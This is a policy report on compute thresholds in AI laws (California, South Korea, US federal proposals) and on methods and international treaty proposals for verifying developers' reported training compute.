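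"Trust but verify" describes how California treats companies' safety claims better than how it determines which companies the law covers. The public can compare a company's published framework with its later conduct, and employees can report violations. But a company decides privately whether it has used more than 10^26 operations, and the law gives the state no regular information to check this. This hardly matters for the best-known developers, who don't dispute that they train frontier models. It is more likely to matter for a company near the threshold that few people are watching.

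### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea, whose vice-minister chaired the OECD's expert group in 2018, now uses a compute threshold in its AI Basic Act. The act and its enforcement decree, which fills in the details, took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The act combines support for the AI industry with safety rules. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* divides these rules into three tracks: transparency for generative and high-impact AI, safety requirements for frontier models, and broader duties for high-impact systems in sensitive fields.

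Compute matters only for frontier models, which South Korea's decree calls high-performance AI. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) reports a threshold of at least 10^26 cumulative floating-point operations. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* mistakenly gives the threshold as 10^26 operations per second, a speed that would take about 100 billion H100s to reach.

According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, a system that crosses the threshold must also use cutting-edge technology and pose a risk that could significantly affect users' safety and fundamental rights. These criteria partly answer the objection that compute is a crude proxy, because they can exclude a large model that is outdated or harmless. They also make coverage harder to predict, because a developer can calculate its compute before training but may have to wait for test results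 to judge the risk. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, which discusses the draft notices that accompanied the decree, describes a wider test, covering systems above 10^26 or "otherwise designated as frontier/high-risk".

Operators of high-performance AI must manage risks throughout a system's life and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. This is a more direct duty to the government than California's publication rules, but it concerns the operator's safety work. The amount of compute determines who must file, though as Cooley and Baker Botts describe the duty, operators do not have to report that amount. The ministry can carry out fact-finding inspections and order an operator to correct or suspend its activity, so it has a way to request compute records if it doubts a company's count. Foreign operators without an office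 in South Korea must appoint a local agent whom the ministry can contact.

The Asia Business Daily reported in September 2025 that no domestic or foreign model yet met the standard, though the government expected some soon. Kumar and Manning had counted about two models above 10^26 operations five months earlier. The difference may come from the additional criteria, or from outsiders having to estimate the compute of most large models. If estimates were the reason, the ministry, like a US state, could not be sure whether its law applied to anyone unless developers disclosed their compute.

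The ministry rejected calls to suspend the obligations but promised to enforce them flexibly and suspend fines temporarily, Yoo (2025) reported in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* a month before the act took effect.

### The federal dispute of 2026

At the federal level, the disagreement in 2026 was over whether to set a compute threshold and, if so, how high. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary regime for frontier models but set no compute threshold. Crowell & Moring note that the order leaves the director of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence agency, to decide which models to cover, based on a classified test of what a model can do.

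Such a test can catch a small model with dangerous skills, and keeping the test secret makes it harder for a developer to train a model to score poorly. But the order does badly on the three standards that California's Department of Technology has to apply. A developer can't know before training whether its model will be covered or work this out from published rules, and nobody outside the government and the company can check it. These weaknesses matter less while participation is voluntary, but they would be serious in a law with fines, because a company needs to know in advance what it has to comply with.

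The main legislative proposals all use compute thresholds. A draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, reportedly uses 10^26 operations, the same threshold as the states. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, drafted a bill with a threshold of 10^25 and additional tests based on revenue or spending. A bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar also uses 10^25.

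David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, objects that a threshold of 10^25 operations would reach smaller firms. The available figures support him if the threshold is based on compute alone. Many start-ups can raise the $7 million to $13 million that a training run of that size costs, and far more models have passed 10^25 than 10^26.

The objection is much weaker against a bill that also tests a company's size. Under Anthropic's design, a firm that spends $13 million on a training run but has modest revenue and a modest budget would stay outside the law, however much compute it used. The number of smaller firms the bill would still cover depends more on the dollar amounts than on the choice between 10^25 and 10^26. If legislators set the spending threshold low enough, it would also cover the start-up in the earlier example, which earns little but spends $400 million on training.

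Once a size test protects small companies, legislators can choose a compute threshold for other reasons. A lower threshold covers more of the efficient models that large companies build, including some that get their abilities from reasoning training or distillation. With a threshold of 10^26, a company could release a highly capable model trained with slightly less compute and have no obligations for it. A lower threshold also means more paperwork for models that are no longer among the most advanced. This adds little work when a company writes one safety framework for all its models, but more when the law requires a separate report or test for each model.

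Anthropic is large enough to fall under any of these proposals and would gain if its smaller competitors had to bear the same costs. The size tests in its draft are evidence against that motive, because they would exempt the competitors least able to afford compliance. They would not exempt a mid-sized rival that has just passed the limits, and Sacks's concern remains reasonable for such a company.

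A US threshold of 10^25 would match the EU's, but developers would still face different rules on what to count, who has to file and whether they must give the authority the compute figure. A federal threshold could also affect state law, because California's Department of Technology has to align its recommended definitions with any that Congress or a federal agency adopts by law or regulation, as far as this fits the purposes of the state law. A federal statute at 10^25 would give the department a reason to recommend the same number to the state legislature, while a classified test would give it no definition to copy.

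## How reported figures could be checked, and proposals for an international agreement

When a developer notifies the European Commission that a model took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the Commission receives the figure and an account of how the developer reached it. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the EU, the 2023 US order and the UK's voluntary scheme all relied on self-reported figures, without an independent technical way to confirm them. These reports can be incomplete, by mistake or on purpose. An authority can check them against several kinds of evidence.

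| Evidence | What it shows | What it reveals to the authority | Does it work today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training records | How many operations one run took | The model's size, data and methods | As paperwork, but not yet as proof |
| Cloud company's records | Chip types, hours and network use for each customer | Who rents how much, and when | Yes |
| Chip sales and inventories | How many chips a company or country has | Where computing capacity is | Partly |
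| Power use | How much work a site could have done | Little about the model | Yes, as a rough check |
| Signals from the chips | How many operations they performed, and where they are | Possibly nothing else | Mostly not |

### Records, chips and electricity

The simplest way to check training records is to repeat the developer's calculation using both standard methods. For Llama 3.1 405B, the two results were within about 16% of each other. If the results agree, the records are consistent, but they could still be false.

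A stronger check is to repeat part of the training. The developer regularly saves a copy of the model's parameters and records which data it used between copies. A verifier then picks a stretch of training, reruns it from one saved copy and compares the result with the next saved copy. Only a sample has to be repeated, so this takes far less computing than a second full training run. But the verifier needs the model and the data, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. One proposed remedy is to rerun the sample on a neutral cluster that both sides trust. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates the method as still needing research, because nobody has proved that the existing protocols are secure.

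Cloud companies already record chip types, chip hours, power draw and network traffic to bill customers and detect fraud. These records would have been useful for the reports on foreign customers that the United States proposed in 2024. Chip hours alone give only an upper limit on training compute, so it helps to know which jobs are training. Software can identify them without reading the customer's code, and researchers have achieved 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who don't cooperate. The records also omit machines that developers own, and data protection law complicates sending them across borders.

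For chips that developers own, the best evidence is sales and inventories. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI has matched only 15% of the total to specific facilities, though it looked only for large ones. Officials can therefore estimate fairly well how many chips a big company has, but they can learn much less about where the chips are. A registry that tracks each chip from factory to destruction would help with locating them. Governments could set one up fairly soon, since fewer than two dozen factories were making advanced chips in 2023. Like other compute data, the registry could attract spies, and it could also help an oppressive government control who uses the chips.

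Electricity meters provide another ceiling. About 10,000 H100s draw 10 megawatts, or one kilowatt each, so at 40% of peak speed each kilowatt-hour pays for

(989 × 10^12) × 0.4 × 3,600 ≈ 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP.

A training run of 10^26 FLOP then takes about 70 gigawatt-hours. If a site with H100s used 30 gigawatt-hours in a year, it can't have completed such a run that year at that efficiency. Newer chips do more work per kilowatt-hour, so the official also has to know which chips the site has. A high reading is weak evidence of a training run, because climate simulations use a lot of power too. No published study has measured how often power-based detection would raise a false alarm.

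Satellite images can show whether a large site is missing from a list of declared ones. In one test, software searching such images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. A cluster of H100s at the US order's reporting threshold needs about 100 megawatts, ten times the size above which the software found every site.

The most direct evidence would come from the chips. The H100 already counts its operations, but NVIDIA designed the counters for debugging and the chip's firmware can access them, so they are useful only where the authority trusts the owner. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop chips with secure mechanisms of this kind, and four more years before enough of them are in use. A chip's location is easier to check. A server at a known place sends the chip a request and times the reply.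 Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. A network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

A secure counter would be the best compromise between proof and secrecy because it could transmit one total and nothing about the model. Until such counters exist, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests giving inspectors more access. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras in data centres immediately, but their visits would expose more of a company's work than a counter would.

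### A yearly bound on what a declaration can leave out

Just as the number of chips in a country limits how much training can take place there, a cluster's speed limits how much its owner can do. A declared cluster at 10^20 operations per second, running for a year at 40% of its peak speed, performs

10^20 × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 1.3 × 10^27 operations,

which leaves room for about twelve runs of 10^26. If the owner declares three, at most nine more could be missing from the declaration. Each other use of the cluster that the authority confirms reduces the number of runs that could be missing. Scher and Thiergart call this "compute accounting". The data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, a verifier checks the entries, and the owner then has to show that too few chip hours remain for a prohibited run.

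If the verifier has confirmed what the cluster did on 340 days of the year, 25 days remain unchecked. A run of 10^26 operations would take 29 days at 40% of peak speed, which is too long to fit, but only 23 days at 50%. To rule out such a run without guessing the cluster's efficiency, the verifier has to assume full speed.

| Size of run to rule out | Time it takes at full speed | Largest share of the year that can stay unexplained |
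|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | 11.6 days | 3.2% |
| 10^25 operations | 28 hours | 0.32% |
| 10^24 operations | 2.8 hours | 0.03% |

The records therefore have to account for about 97% of the cluster's time for a threshold of 10^26, and more than 99.9% for one of 10^24. Lowering a threshold covers more developers and also requires far more exact checks. The declared speed must be the fastest the chips can reach in any format suitable for training, or the bound will be too low.

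The bound applies only to clusters that the authority knows about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats finding undeclared data centres as a separate task, alongside checking declared work and accounting for how known data centres' time is used.

### Checks between rival governments

A national regulator can order a company to produce its records and fine it if they are false. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes today's tools as sufficient for national reporting rules. Verification between rival governments is harder, because neither can punish the other's companies or assume that the other's inspectors are honest.

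Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent ways to check compliance between states, so that a weakness in one does not ruin the whole system. Three rely on equipment: security features in the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work. Governments could begin using the human sources with little preparation, but it is unclear how well those sources would work. The equipment still needs considerable development. The proposal is a working paper based on published research and 18 expert interviews, and it covers only the use of thousands of chips over several months.

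Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They reach this view on pessimistic assumptions, including rapid improvement in training methods and the use of AI for military secrets. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives an estimate of six to eight years or more for the strongest tools. The estimates probably differ partly because the second depends on new chips replacing old ones, while Harack and colleagues describe a scheme that adds separate verification devices to data centres.

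These forecasts concern agreements that limit what states may do. An agreement that only required reports could probably work with weaker checks. A state that secretly breaks a limit on training may gain a military advantage over states that comply, whereas an omitted report mainly leaves other governments less informed.

### Who would declare what

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. No government has adopted it, but MIRI presented it again in its *Summary* (May 2026).

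Under the draft, governments report to a new international office, the Coalition Technical Body. A government must submit an estimate of the total compute, along with all the training code and data, before anyone in its territory starts a training run above 10^22 FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run in writing. The draft bans runs above 10^24 FLOP and more than 10^23 FLOP of further training on existing models.

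Governments also have to declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each government submits a register of its clusters that lists the chips' location, type, number, connections and, where available, serial numbers. It updates the register at least every 90 days and gives 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips.

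The two kinds of declaration support each other. Sixteen H100s would need about two years at full speed to perform 10^24 operations, and about five years at 40% of peak, so the limit on unregistered clusters makes a banned run very slow outside monitored sites. A run of 10^22 operations would take the same chips about a week at full speed, which Scher and colleagues consider long enough that hobbyists would not cross the reporting threshold by accident.

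The draft's reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP is a thousandth of the EU's and a ten-thousandth of the one in the US state laws. A training run of that size costs about $13,000, assuming an H100 rents for $1.80 an hour and runs at 40% of its peak speed. Many university laboratories could afford that, so the draft would cover small developers too.

Other proposals set higher thresholds. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, including MIRI's draft, and found that five provide for reports on compute use and seven for a registry of chip locations. Only four specify an amount of compute: MIRI's draft, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre, and a plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues for a "pause button" on AI development.

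| Proposal | Training runs that need monitoring or a licence | Training runs it bans | Clusters that need monitoring or a licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | Above 10^22 FLOP | Above 10^24 FLOP | More than 16 H100s |
| *A Narrow Path* | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^27 FLOP | Above 10^17 FLOP/s, or about 100 H100s |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^27 FLOP | Above 10^18 FLOP/s, or about 1,000 H100s |
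| "Pause button" plan | None given | Above 10^25 FLOP | None given |

*A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre) would require a licence and an authority's approval before any large training run, so the authority would learn of each run in advance, as the Commission is supposed to under the AI Act. Their licensing threshold is the same as the EU's notification threshold. Both would also ban the largest clusters, those above 10^19 FLOP/s in *A Narrow Path* and above 10^20 in *Keep the Future Human*. Under the 2023 US order, owners of clusters above 10^20 only had to report them.

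*New AI safety treaty paper out*, a forum post that summarizes a review of treaty proposals since 2023, recommends strict oversight above a compute threshold. An international network of national AI safety institutes, which partly exists already, would supervise audits of models, information security and company governance, and could pause projects with unacceptable risks.

Governments would also have to agree on how to count operations. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier draft, sets one threshold for regulation and a higher one for prohibition, and defines a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers. MIRI's draft uses the raw number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. The EU makes no adjustment for precision. Without a common rule, two countries could declare different amounts for the same training run.

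### Secrecy, sovereignty and feasibility

Scher and colleagues concede that their verification could leak sensitive information. Under their draft, foreign officials would see the code and data behind every reported run, which is much more than a compute figure. The draft requires supervised access and logs of who saw what, and it bars inspectors from taking away data or storage devices, but an inspector could still remember a valuable technique. Harack and colleagues describe the problem as a trade-off between transparency and security, because a state that proves its compliance may expose the systems its defence depends on.

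Governments have accepted similar risks before. The naval powers exchanged inventories of their largest warships under the Washington Treaty of 1922, and the START I treaty of 1991 included a classified agreement on sharing the locations of strategic weapons. These precedents support a register of clusters better than they support access to training code, because stolen code is immediately useful, while a country can't copy a rival's warship just from knowing its size.

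The sovereignty objection is strongest for countries that neither make advanced chips nor lead in AI. In MIRI's draft, the United States and China initially form the Executive Council, and each can veto the technical body's decisions. Other countries would have to declare their clusters and training runs without a vote on the thresholds, although the council could later admit more members. Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement as reflecting who has power over AI today. Chip-importing countries already worry about American dominance, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, and they would object most to chips that a foreign authority could switch off, a power that a system of declarations doesn't need.

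Critics also doubt that such an agreement could work. Milton Mueller argues that AI computing is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require unrealistic control over computing in general. His objection is more convincing against MIRI's threshold of 16 chips than against a duty for clusters of 100,000. Koopmanschap and Barten find that data centres nobody is trying to hide are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100s, and much harder to detect below that size. They base this limit on a single analysis of public sources, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller data centres.

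Better training methods make the problem worse over time. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps halving about every eight months, a capability that now requires as much compute as the draft's limit for banned runs will require only as much as its reporting threshold in a little over four years. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research that makes training more efficient, which they call controversial but necessary. One objection to the limit is that many models trained with far more than 10^24 FLOP are already in use and have not caused a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can predict how much compute will be dangerous, so the limit should leave a margin for better methods.

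Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty does not exist, and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. A common reporting system could be one such measure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* discusses a model from financial regulation, the Financial Action Task Force, whose member governments adopt common standards against money laundering and review one another's compliance. Under a similar system for compute, governments would agree on one unit, one threshold and one form, collect the figures under their own laws, and let other members review how well they do so. This would not require a treaty or foreign inspectors in data centres. The EU already collects suitable figures above 10^25 FLOP, while South Korea and the three US states would first have to ask developers for the amount of compute.
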